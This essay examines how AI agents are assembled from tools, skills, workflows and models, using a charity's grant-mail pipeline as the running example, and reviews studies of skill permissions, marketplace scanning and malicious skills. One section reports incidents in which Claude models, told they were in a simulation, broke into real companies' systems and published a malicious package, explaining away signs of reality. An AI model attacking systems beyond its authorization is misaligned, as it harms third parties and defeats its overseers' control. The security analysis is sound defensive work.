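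Constraints don't filter what an app returns. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search may return a message containing it. In the grants pipeline, a rule about recipients would keep the summary within the charity, but it wouldn't stop the agent from copying a sentence from a message into a web search.

Memory makes the agent's behaviour even less fixed. A workspace agent can save notes and use them in later sessions, and in ChatGPT it keeps a separate memory for each user. If one colleague tells the grants agent to skip newsletters, it may omit a message for them that it would include for someone else, even though nobody has edited its instructions.

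The main advantage of this method is that more people can use it. OpenAI's announcement quotes an engineer at Rippling, a business software company, who reported that a sales consultant there built and tested an agent without an engineering team. The agent took over work that used to occupy sales staff for five or six hours a week. This is another testimonial, but it is plausible that the method opens agent building to more people, since far more people can brief a colleague than can split a job into nodes and conditions. Briefings work because the listener fills the gaps, and here the model fills them. The charity's description leaves out whether to open attachments and what to do with a message from somebody whose organization has no website. On the canvas, the user would have had to decide at least some of this.

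Attackers can also target the agent builder itself. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported a flaw that attackers could have used to create malicious agents.

### Demonstrating the job in a browser

Li and colleagues built ALLOY for people who know exactly how to do a task but find it hard to describe. This Chrome extension produces a workflow from a single demonstration of the task. For the grants pipeline, a team member might open a message from a youth club, search for the club's name, read its website and email a summary to the others. ALLOY records the clicks, selected and typed text, submitted forms and visited addresses, with details of the page elements involved.

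Three language-model agents process this record. One extracts the user's goals and constraints, another groups the actions into phases, and a third combines their results into a graph of subtasks such as "look up the organization". Each node of the graph has a name, a list of the nodes that must finish before it starts, the tools it needs, and a detailed prompt. The user can rearrange the nodes, edit the prompts, or re-record a single step. When the workflow runs, each node becomes an agent that operates a browser.

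Older systems of this kind replayed the recorded actions and tended to break when a website changed its layout. ALLOY's agents instead follow the purpose of each step, so they can cope with a redesigned page. But this means the demonstration no longer determines the agent's actions. The agent might choose a news article or a forum even if the team member read only the club's own website.

The graph fixes the order in which nodes run, since no node starts until the nodes before it have finished, but it doesn't control the flow of data. All the agents share a session, through which each can see the complete history of the earlier nodes. In pipes and filters, by contrast, a filter gets only what the previous one passes on. If the team adds a final node that posts a public note about the week's applications, and draws an arrow to it from the summary alone, its agent could still see the full messages.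 The browser can also give an agent access that the graph doesn't show. If it is logged in to the mailbox, even the agent for "look up the organization" may be able to open or send mail.

ALLOY also has no loops or conditions. If the team member demonstrated the task with one message, and eight messages or none arrive the next morning, the agents have to work out from their prompts what to do. Reusing a workflow for a new task adds more interpretation, because one model replaces the specific names and addresses with placeholders and another fills these in from a typed request. In the paper's example, the user asks for the "Huawei Mate 60 Pro" and the node descriptions change to "Huawei Mate 50". This is probably a writing error in the paper, but if the tool made the same kind of error, a user would have to reread the nodes to catch it.

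Li and colleagues tested ALLOY with twelve people aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom had used web agents. Each participant did one task with ALLOY, one by building a graph by hand and one by prompting a single agent. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

| Task | Demonstration | Graph built by hand | Single prompted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting on social media | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
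| Planning a trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gathering news on visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Prompting comes last only because of the social media task. On the other two tasks combined, prompting and hand-built graphs each succeeded in 6 of 8 cases, and demonstration in 5 of 8. With four people for each combination of method and task, such differences support almost no conclusions. The case for demonstration rests more on how participants felt about it. On the two harder tasks, they rated their overall experience at an average of 6.13 out of 7 with ALLOY and 4.00 with prompting. These results don't measure safety, because an attempt counted as successful if the participant was satisfied with the outcome.

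ALLOY displays the workflow graph in a side panel and updates it while the user demonstrates. Only two of the twelve participants noticed it changing, although most wanted control over how ALLOY generated it. People generally checked and corrected the workflow after finishing the demonstration or after a run went wrong. One participant found that an agent had used the wrong departure information for a trip, and fixed the prompt. When software infers the graph, users accept the connections more than they choose them, and how much this differs from having no graph depends on how closely they look.

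Demonstration also creates logs that the other methods don't need. Li and colleagues warn that these logs may contain passwords and private page content, and suggest that later versions process them on the user's own device. A demonstration of the grants pipeline would record parts of somebody's application.

### Installing skills into a general agent

The grants team might not need a dedicated agent. If it already has a general-purpose agent that can use the mailbox and the web, someone can install a skill for summarizing incoming mail, perhaps from a colleague or a public marketplace. Agent Skills, an open standard for such packages, describes them as portable folders that turn multi-step tasks into "consistent, auditable procedures".

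Skills are auditable because their instructions are in ordinary language. A team member can read those instructions, if not the scripts that come with them, and compare versions. Consistency is less certain because, as Anthropic explains, the model loads a skill's full text only if it identifies the skill as relevant. When someone on the team asks "Anything interesting today?", the model might load the mail skill, a skill for reading the news, or neither. The user hasn't fixed the order of the steps or which set of instructions applies.

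A skill also doesn't determine which tools are available. A line such as "email the summary to the team" relies on whatever mail tool the agent has. The standard encourages people to reuse skills across products, so the same folder may run in one agent that asks before sending and in another that doesn't. Reading the skill shows what its author intended, but what the agent can connect to depends on its other tools and permissions.

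Skills add flexibility with little effort. The team can add a procedure for expense claims without rebuilding anything, and a later request can use both the new procedure and the existing one. A skill can also include a script for steps that need a fixed result, such as adding up the amounts applicants have requested. Skills also work within the other methods. For example, OpenAI's meeting agent uses one to keep its briefs in the same format.

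OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* announces the end of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and recommends plugins as replacements. A plugin can combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Installing one may therefore add new connections as well as instructions, and a user who reads only the instructions would miss the connections.

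### Fixed workflows and agents side by side

Microsoft has kept both approaches in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents and automations. *Build apps, workflows, and agents together* (Moore, 2026) presents the September 2026 update, which lets people build apps, fixed workflows and agents in one place. In an announcement of the combination, Microsoft argues that workflows and agents make up for each other's weaknesses. It explains that a fixed workflow stops when it meets something unexpected, because nobody can write rules for every format and special case. Agents can handle the unexpected, but don't always behave consistently enough for the repetitive parts of a business process.

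A workflow can call an agent for a step that needs judgement, and an agent can call a workflow for a step that must always happen in the same way. The grants team could use a workflow that starts at 8, fetches the messages and passes them to an agent node with a search tool. The agent returns named fields, such as the organization, its request and some background, and a fixed step puts these into an email to the team. According to Microsoft's documentation, "You don't wire tools together." The agent in the node, like any other agent, decides which of its tools to call, in what order and with what arguments.

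The team could also let an agent read and search freely but have it send the summary through a fixed workflow. The team's address would be built into that workflow, so it could send mail only to the team. This protects the charity only if the agent has no other tool that can send something out.

Microsoft's *Overview of Copilot Studio workflows as tools* calls the workflows deterministic, in contrast to agents that make decisions on the fly. A Microsoft training module specifies that these flows follow a rule-based path but, like AI prompts, can produce different outputs. This is a weaker guarantee than a spreadsheet's IF formula gives, since the formula fixes both the path and the result. The grants workflow would go through the same steps every morning, but two runs on the same messages could give different summaries, and one might leave out an application.

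Some connections in Copilot Studio are also hard to see in the diagram. An agent node has a switch called Work IQ, which gives the agent access to private data (the user's recent mail, chats, calendar and files) without adding a box. A node can also call an existing agent that belongs to another team. If that team later gives its agent a tool for posting messages, the workflow that calls it can post messages too, but its diagram doesn't change. The analyst with the Ozone dashboard had much the same problem, because other people's choices determined what the widgets exchanged.

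A week after Moore presented the September update, *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) introduced agents with their own accounts, memory and triggers. These agents suit jobs like the morning summary, which nobody wants to start by hand. But when an agent starts on its own, people have one less chance to notice that it has begun to work differently.

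Some tools for building AI agents let users fix the connections between steps in advance, whereas a spreadsheet does this automatically. Even when an agent chooses the order of its steps, its tools and permissions limit what it can do, so an agent without access to email cannot send any. Within those limits, predictability matters most where a mistake would reach people outside the organization, as with the address on an email, and flexibility matters most where the input varies, as with the incoming messages.

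Suppose an applicant writes, "As I explained in March, our budget has changed." The fixed pipeline would summarize this message without reading the earlier one. A freer agent could look for the March email and give the team a much better summary. But a stranger's message would then influence what the agent reads in the mailbox, which is one of the two connections that the long drawing excluded.

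## What a component's description leaves out

The grants team can exclude a connection only if it knows the connection is possible, and it depends on the descriptions of the parts to tell. The description of a spreadsheet function like SUM is usually enough, but the parts of an agent are harder to describe.

### Four interfaces

A conventional interface gives a function's name, the types of its inputs and the type of its output. For CHAR, the function from Parnas's index program, the types rule out nearly everything except returning a character, though it may be the wrong one. The table compares CHAR with parts that the grants team might use.

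| Part | What the user typically sees | Example | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Name, input types, output type | CHAR: three whole numbers in, one character out | How the program stores the text |
| Tool | Name, a few sentences, input format | Mail search: some words in, messages out | Whether it searches deleted mail, and how long the service keeps the queries |
| Skill | Name and a short summary | "Summarizes incoming mail" | Which tools the instructions call for, and what the scripts do |
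| Model | Name and version | Text in, text out | How often it guesses, and when it disregards an instruction |

Under the principle of information hiding, a component's description can omit all of these details because the parts connect without them. But the details in the last three rows can matter a great deal to the people whose mail the agent reads.

The types are also less informative than those in the brain-imaging workflows. There, an image labelled "NotAligned" can't go into a program that requires "Aligned", so a type check can catch an unsuitable input. Tools, skills and models mostly exchange ordinary text, which has the same type whatever it contains. A type check would accept a stranger's message as input to almost any part of the agent.

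### Instructions that are also the program

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a skill, one for reviewing code. Its main file begins with a name, the description "Analyze code for security issues", some phrases that should trigger the skill, and permission to read files and run shell commands. (A shell runs typed commands and can do almost anything on a computer that the user can.) The instructions below this tell the agent to read the source files, run a script on each one and write a report.

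An agent follows the text of a skill, so changing a sentence can change what the agent does, whereas a programmer can rewrite the description of ordinary software without affecting what the program does. Even rewording the skill's short summary can change when the model loads the skill.

The agent follows the same instructions the user reads, which helps people who don't program because the instructions can't fall out of date the way a manual does. But a skill has no separate statement of what its instructions should achieve. If a program doesn't match its manual, somebody can notice and work out which is wrong. An instruction to forward every invoice to an outside accountant may be correct or a bad mistake, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

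The effect of the text also depends on the model. Suppose the grants team's skill includes the line "Tell the team at once about anything urgent." One model might send an extra email twice a year, and another might send one whenever an applicant writes "URGENT" in the subject line. A team member can read this part of the skill in full and still be unable to predict how often the emails will come.

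### Authority that skills do not declare

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured how much skills can do and how much of it their authors declare. They had a language model read every file in 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. The files contained evidence that half of the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could use credentials such as passwords and access keys. Seven in ten had at least one capability of this kind.

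An installed skill can direct how the agent uses its existing access, even though installing it grants no new access. Most of the skills with extensive capabilities were apparently not meant to cause harm, so a marketplace that screens only for malicious skills would not flag them.

A skill's author can list tools in a field called "allowed-tools". Pandey and colleagues explain that this field grants approval in advance, though its name suggests a limit. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. A user who sees only file reading on the list might wrongly conclude that the skill can't send anything.

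Few authors use the field. Of the 6,061 listings whose metadata the software could read, 770 listed any tools. The researchers compared these lists with the capabilities they had inferred from the files:

| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list matches the files | 166 | 22% |
| It only understates | 300 | 39% |
| It only overstates | 147 | 19% |
| It understates some capabilities and overstates others | 157 | 20% |

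Fifty-nine percent of the lists understated something, most often shell commands or network access. A list that omits network access misleads the reader, but an agent that normally asks before using the network will still do so. Listing an unnecessary tool makes the skill look more powerful than it is and also stops the agent from asking before it uses that tool.

Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions mostly found the opposite error, in which developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using anything its developer didn't request, so a developer who requests too little soon finds that the app doesn't work. A skill works just as well when its list of permissions is incomplete or missing.

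Under the specification, the field lists tools to approve in advance, but Pandey and colleagues judge the lists as if they were supposed to describe everything the skill can do. A skill author who wants the agent to ask before every shell command has good reason to leave the shell off the list, so the 59% does not mean that skill authors were dishonest. The field also has no place for credentials, so the comparison ignores them.

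The capability figures are less certain than the counts of declarations because a model inferred them. When the researchers ran the skills in an isolated environment, they recorded shell use for only about one in twelve. That share is probably too low, since one run tries only a few of the things a skill can do, but it is far below the inferred figure. Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, employs three of the five authors, and no outsider has checked the scanner's labels. The sample also excludes the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that seven out of eight listings declared no tools, because checking that only requires looking at the field.

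### Architectural mismatch

Even a complete list of capabilities would describe the skill only in isolation. Components can also fail together because each was built for a different kind of system. This problem badly delayed one of Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom's projects, and they later named it in *Architectural Mismatch* (1995).

A group wanted to build Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software architects, and expected to get most of it from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, and two mechanisms that let programs communicate. Other projects had used all four successfully. The group estimated that connecting them would take six months and one person-year of work. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the result was huge and slow. At first, saving a diagram with about 20 objects took several minutes.

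One of the worst problems was that three of the four packages were each built to run the program from their own event loop, which is code that waits for something to happen and then calls whatever should respond. These loops were incompatible. To get the graphical interface to respond to messages from other tools, the group had to work out how the interface's loop operated and rewrite it.

The database was designed for tools that worked independently of each other, so it treated simultaneous access as a conflict and locked the data. But tools in Aesop were meant to work together, and one could be left waiting for data that another had locked. The group wrote its own software to manage access.

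Architectural mismatch occurs when components make conflicting assumptions about the system around them. Garlan and colleagues found assumptions about the components themselves, the connectors, the overall structure and the order in which developers build the system. They wrote that developers never document these assumptions, and that doing so would at least let designers find conflicts early.

In a follow-up, *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) point out that they had the source code, knew the programming languages and used every package as advertised, so hidden code did not cause the mismatch. Showing users more of a component's internals may not help much with this kind of problem. They need to know what the component expects from its surroundings, which may not be written in the code either.

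By 2009, programmers had better ways to record such expectations, but few used them. Garlan and colleagues called the documentation of the time "impoverished at best". They also named two newer difficulties that are now common in agents: components that can't trust each other, and systems whose connections change while they run.

Mismatches may be harder to notice in an agent than they were in Aesop, where code failed to compile or ran intolerably slowly. A language model can often make badly matched parts work together. If one tool returns the date 03/04/2026 and the next needs the name of the month, the model will pick March or April and continue. Likewise, a skill written for an agent that asks the user before sending email will run without errors in an agent that doesn't ask.

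### A simulation with an internet connection

A serious recent case involved experts rather than end users. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a computer on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, this was a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, supplied by another company, Irregular, did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

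The models broke into real organizations' systems. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

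The prompt and the environment had been prepared with different assumptions about the network. The prompt's assumption was written down, unlike those of the packages Garlan and colleagues used in Aesop. But it was written for the model, and nobody checked it against the machines. Stating an assumption helps only if a person or a program checks it. The prompts also left out which systems the models were allowed to attack.

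In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth incident. The assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

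The main evidence comes from restarting the models at points in the original transcripts with some of the text changed. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 behaved about the same when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

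The mismatch made the attacks possible, but it doesn't fully explain them. The tests also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products, and the prompts told the models to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the underlying mistake is still easy to make there. A user might write "This is only a test" in an agent's instructions while the mail tool is connected to the real mailbox, and neither one's description would reveal the conflict.

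### Different models behind the same interface

In most tools for building agents, the user picks the model from a menu and can switch to another without changing anything else. The connections still work because every model takes in and returns text, but the agent's behaviour may change considerably.

One difference is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), is a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it to calculate what it calls a hallucination rate:

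> wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort gave a wrong answer to 59% of these questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Both models mostly declined the rest or gave part of the answer.

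For the grants team, a wrong answer could be an invented founding date for a youth club, which would look no different from a real one in the summary. These percentages don't predict how often that would happen, because the test measures recall, whereas the team's agent can search the web. But many small clubs have almost no online presence, and when a search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or report the answer as unknown.

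A general ranking of models doesn't reveal this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis's overall index, and second for the share of factual questions it answered correctly. The model with the lowest hallucination rate isn't always the best choice either. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable, but a charity that forwards the summary unread would be safer with Carbon.

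Versions from the same company can differ just as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because it comes from a newer version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

OpenAI's own figures for the same two models were much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the reported hallucination rates that same day, from 4.2% to 2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate. Both companies found that the newer model was better, but 2% and 51% can hardly measure the same thing.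 Either number would mislead a user who saw it on a label without its definition.

### What a safety description would list

A description that covered these gaps could still be short. For the grants team's mail skill, it might look like this, with invented details:

- **Data:** reads the text of new messages in one mailbox, but not attachments. Sends the names of organizations to a search service, which keeps them for 30 days.
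- **Actions:** sends one email per run, to an address that the user sets. Runs one script, which has no network access.
- **Failures:** left out at least one application in 3 of 200 test runs.
- **Version:** skill 1.4, tested with one named version of the model.
- **Conditions tested:** up to 40 messages a day, in English. Not tested with messages that contain instructions to the agent.
- **Assumptions:** the agent asks before it sends anything.

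Some of what a description leaves out is fairly easy to check. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could work out a skill's capabilities from its files, instead of relying on the author. Their sample profile, for an imaginary skill that uploads reports, lists shell commands, file reading, credentials and network access. It also includes advice that the reviewer ask how sensitive the report is and whether its destination is authorized. The assessor would sign the profile and tie it to the version inspected. The signature proves who made the profile and which files it covers, but the assessor could still have missed something.

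Tying a profile to a version is difficult because a skill may rely on other software whose version isn't fixed. Of the 2,871 skills in the study that relied on other software, 99% did not fix the version of at least one piece of it. The script in the mail skill might therefore download newer code next month, even if no file that the assessor signed has changed.

Tools that run on a provider's own server are harder to verify. The grants team can see what it sends to a search service but not how long the service keeps it. Only the provider, or an auditor with access to the server, can confirm the 30-day retention period. The platform can often make a statement about a component's actions true by enforcing it. If the agent software blocks network access for a script, nobody has to trust the author's claim that the script doesn't use it.

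Outsiders can also measure failure rates, as Artificial Analysis does, if they publish what they counted. Gaps in the tested conditions are harder to spot, because readers notice an omission only if they already suspect it matters. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. A complete and accurate list of its earlier tests would probably not have made many readers think of that combination.

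Pandey and colleagues also leave open whether such a profile would help people make better decisions. The profile would at least give a careful coworker something to read, which most skill listings do not.

### What suppliers have to pass on

Developers of large models already publish something similar, called a model card or system card, which reports a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. The developer decides much of what the card contains and can include only what it has found. Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of the behaviour in the incidents, but its audits before release did not show that the behaviour could be so severe. A card also describes the model by itself, without the tools and skills that a user adds.

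The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Under the amended Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, providers of such systems must have written agreements with third parties that supply a model, tool, service or component for them. Both sides must specify in the agreement "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" for the provider to comply with the Act. The earlier wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, did not name models, although CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) counted them among the components. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April 2026 that parliamentary officials had also provisionally agreed to penalties for breaches.

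Before the amendment, the article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to IAPP's *AI High-risk Value Chain* (2025), a conference programme. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system, so the original date is no longer reliable.

Even when it applies, Article 25 will do little for most people who assemble agents. The supplier and the provider decide between them what information is necessary, and the article gives nothing directly to the user. It also exempts tools and components, other than general-purpose models, that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Many skills in public marketplaces would presumably be exempt.

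The grants team's morning summary is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the article would not entitle the charity to any information about the parts. If the charity had the same agent rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and need written agreements with its suppliers. The model's developer would then have to cooperate, but a volunteer who had published the ranking skill under an open-source licence would not.

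## What vetting a repository can show

The grants team is unlikely to find a mail skill in a public marketplace with the kind of signed profile that Pandey and colleagues propose. But it may well find a scan result, because several marketplaces now scan their skills automatically and publish the results.

People who call a component "vetted" can mean that it is not malicious, that it is not faulty, or that it suits a particular use. A mail skill could steal passwords. One written by an honest author could still leave out one application in fifty. One that works perfectly could send applicants' names to a search service, which might be fine for a gardening club but not for a charity that helps people leave violent partners. Marketplace scanners mainly look for malice and risky behaviour, so the team learns little from a good result about whether the skill works or fits the job.

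### Five kinds of check

The simplest check is to record who published a component. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined ClawHub, the public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. On 22 June 2026 it had 65,175 skills, and 99.82% of them had a named owner. The name belongs to an account and may reveal little about the person behind it. But if one skill turns out to be malicious, the marketplace can use the name to find everything else the account has published.

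A skill from a trusted developer can still have security flaws. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill was genuine, but it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear access control, and its description barely disclosed this.

Automatic scanning comes next. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of ClawHub's scanners. They describe three:

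- VirusTotal collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines on the skill's files.
- A static analyser searches the code and text for suspicious patterns without running anything.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to judge, for example, whether the instructions give an agent more power than the task needs.

Another language model then uses the scan results and information about the publisher to rate each skill. On 31 May 2026, it rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means only that somebody should review the skill before trusting it.

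A human reviewer can judge whether a skill's behaviour makes sense for its purpose, but this takes time. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues had two security researchers label 200 skills. The two needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill and at first disagreed about 34. According to a later study of scanners, the marketplace SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files. At 15 minutes each, reading them all once would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people.

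Users don't fill this gap. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills on ClawHub had no stars or comments, and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments during the study.

An organization can also keep its own list of allowed components. This is the only one of the five checks in which the person deciding is likely to know what the component is for.

Finally, a marketplace can remove a component after somebody reports it. Removal shows that the marketplace took the complaint seriously, but other components may still be listed only because nobody has looked at them.

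### Scientific repositories, marketplaces and administrators' lists

Scientists shared workflows long before anyone shared skills. *The Taverna workflow suite* describes their best-known repository, myExperiment, which opened in 2007 and offered workflows that others could combine and modify. In June 2011 it had 1,111 workflows for Taverna, the tool that some of Dwivedi and colleagues' interviewees used. These were few enough for the developers of a related tool, described in *Tavaxy*, to sort by hand. They picked out 296 for analysing genetic and protein sequences, and replaced many of the remote services in them with local programs so that the workflows depended less on other people's servers.

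Biodiversity researchers had their own group on the site, with almost 40 workflows. *BioVeL*, an account of their project, argues that sharing workflows helps peer review of both methods and results. Peer reviewers mostly ask whether a method is sound and whether it suits the question. Skill scanners hardly address these two meanings of "vetted". Peer review also works best in a small field, where authors care about their reputation.

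Even there, people often could not understand a workflow from the workflow alone. *Structuring research methods and data with the research object model* points out that workflows lack some of the necessary data and background information.

In June 2026, ClawHub had almost 60 times as many skills as myExperiment had Taverna workflows in 2011, and its collection had nearly doubled in the previous three months. That is too many skills for anyone to know them all. The maintainers of a smaller library can still explain scan results one by one. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) presents a library of 163 skills for research agents, 11 of which had critical findings when scanned. Eight of the 11 fit a pattern in which a skill uses its own access key to log in to its own service, which the maintainers had already documented as a false alarm.

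According to OpenAI, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu decide which tools and actions each group of users can access, and who may build and share agents. They can also inspect an agent's configuration and past runs, and suspend the agent. An administrator at a large charity could let the grants team read mail and search the web, but allow only the communications team to write to people outside the charity.

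An administrator's list of approved tools can reflect the organization's own rules about confidential data, which a marketplace's vetting does not cover. But the administrator usually approves a tool for a group of people, who may then use it for jobs the administrator never considered. The administrator also relies on the same descriptions and scan results as everyone else, and in a small charity may just be the person who opened the account.

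### Why one study found 26.1% and another 0.16%

Two studies of the same two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, produced very different figures. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 they analysed. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, took a snapshot of 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. Yi Liu was a lead author of both studies. The marketplaces can't have changed enough in a month to explain the difference.

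The studies counted different things. In the first, "vulnerability" covers deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could cause harm even if nobody intended it. A skill counts if it doesn't fix the versions of the software it relies on, or if it asks for more access than it needs. Many tools for security testers also count, because they are meant to do dangerous things. The researchers found what they considered strong signs of malicious intent in only 5.2% of the skills, and they did not confirm that intent.

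The studies also required different evidence. The first study used automatic scanners to select candidates and a language model to judge them. When tested on the 200 skills that people had labelled, this method found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable. Because the verdicts varied somewhat between runs and with the wording of the prompt, the researchers estimated that 23% to 30% of skills were vulnerable.

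In the second study, a skill had to misbehave while the researchers watched:

1. A search for suspicious patterns in code and instructions selected 4,287 of the 98,380 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait. In 762 cases, they recorded something suspicious, such as a connection to an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers read the logs and code of all 762, and agreed that 157 were malicious.

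The count of 157 malicious skills could be too low. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills without suspicious patterns. When they reread a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93.2% contained something that had not activated in time. The paper doesn't establish how much of it was harmful. If all of it was, the snapshot would contain about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4% of the total.

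It could also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and judged only 95 malicious. They considered 34 benign and the other 28 either risky without bad intent or impossible to classify.

A third count is closer to the second. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 82 of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, or 0.06%, are malicious and hide their purpose. The count excludes security-testing tools and openly malicious skills.

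For the grants team, 26.1% is roughly the share of skills that deserve a closer look, and 0.16% is roughly the share that researchers had caught in an attack. Neither is the probability that the skill the team picks will harm it. One publisher, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills caught, so users looking for those brands faced a much higher risk than others. Downloads are also uneven, with the most popular tenth of skills on ClawHub accounting for almost half of them.

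### How often scanners agree and err

Scanners rarely flag the same skills. Xiong and Zhang compared the results of three scanners for 61,990 skills on ClawHub. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, another marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

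Some disagreement is expected because scanners look for different things. In the ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues published, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the skills with a final verdict of "malicious", while SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8%. Of the skills with a final verdict of "suspicious", VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. But a language model gave the final verdicts, so these figures don't show which scanner was right.

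To address that question, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, some with several language models, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | None | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
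| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% |
| skill-vetter (community) | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter (community) | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall result, but no marketplace in the study uses that combination. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. With GPT-5.4, the same scanner caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged almost five times as many benign ones. ClawHub's own rules never flagged a benign skill, but they missed more than 90% of the malicious ones, so ClawHub depends heavily on its other scanners. Scanners might do better with newer models than those tested.

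Many false alarms concerned things that the skill had to do. For example, ClawCall makes phone calls for its user, and a scanner blocked it for sending its access key to the ClawCall service, which is how it logs in. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of findings behind false alarms, 36% involved access to credentials or local files.

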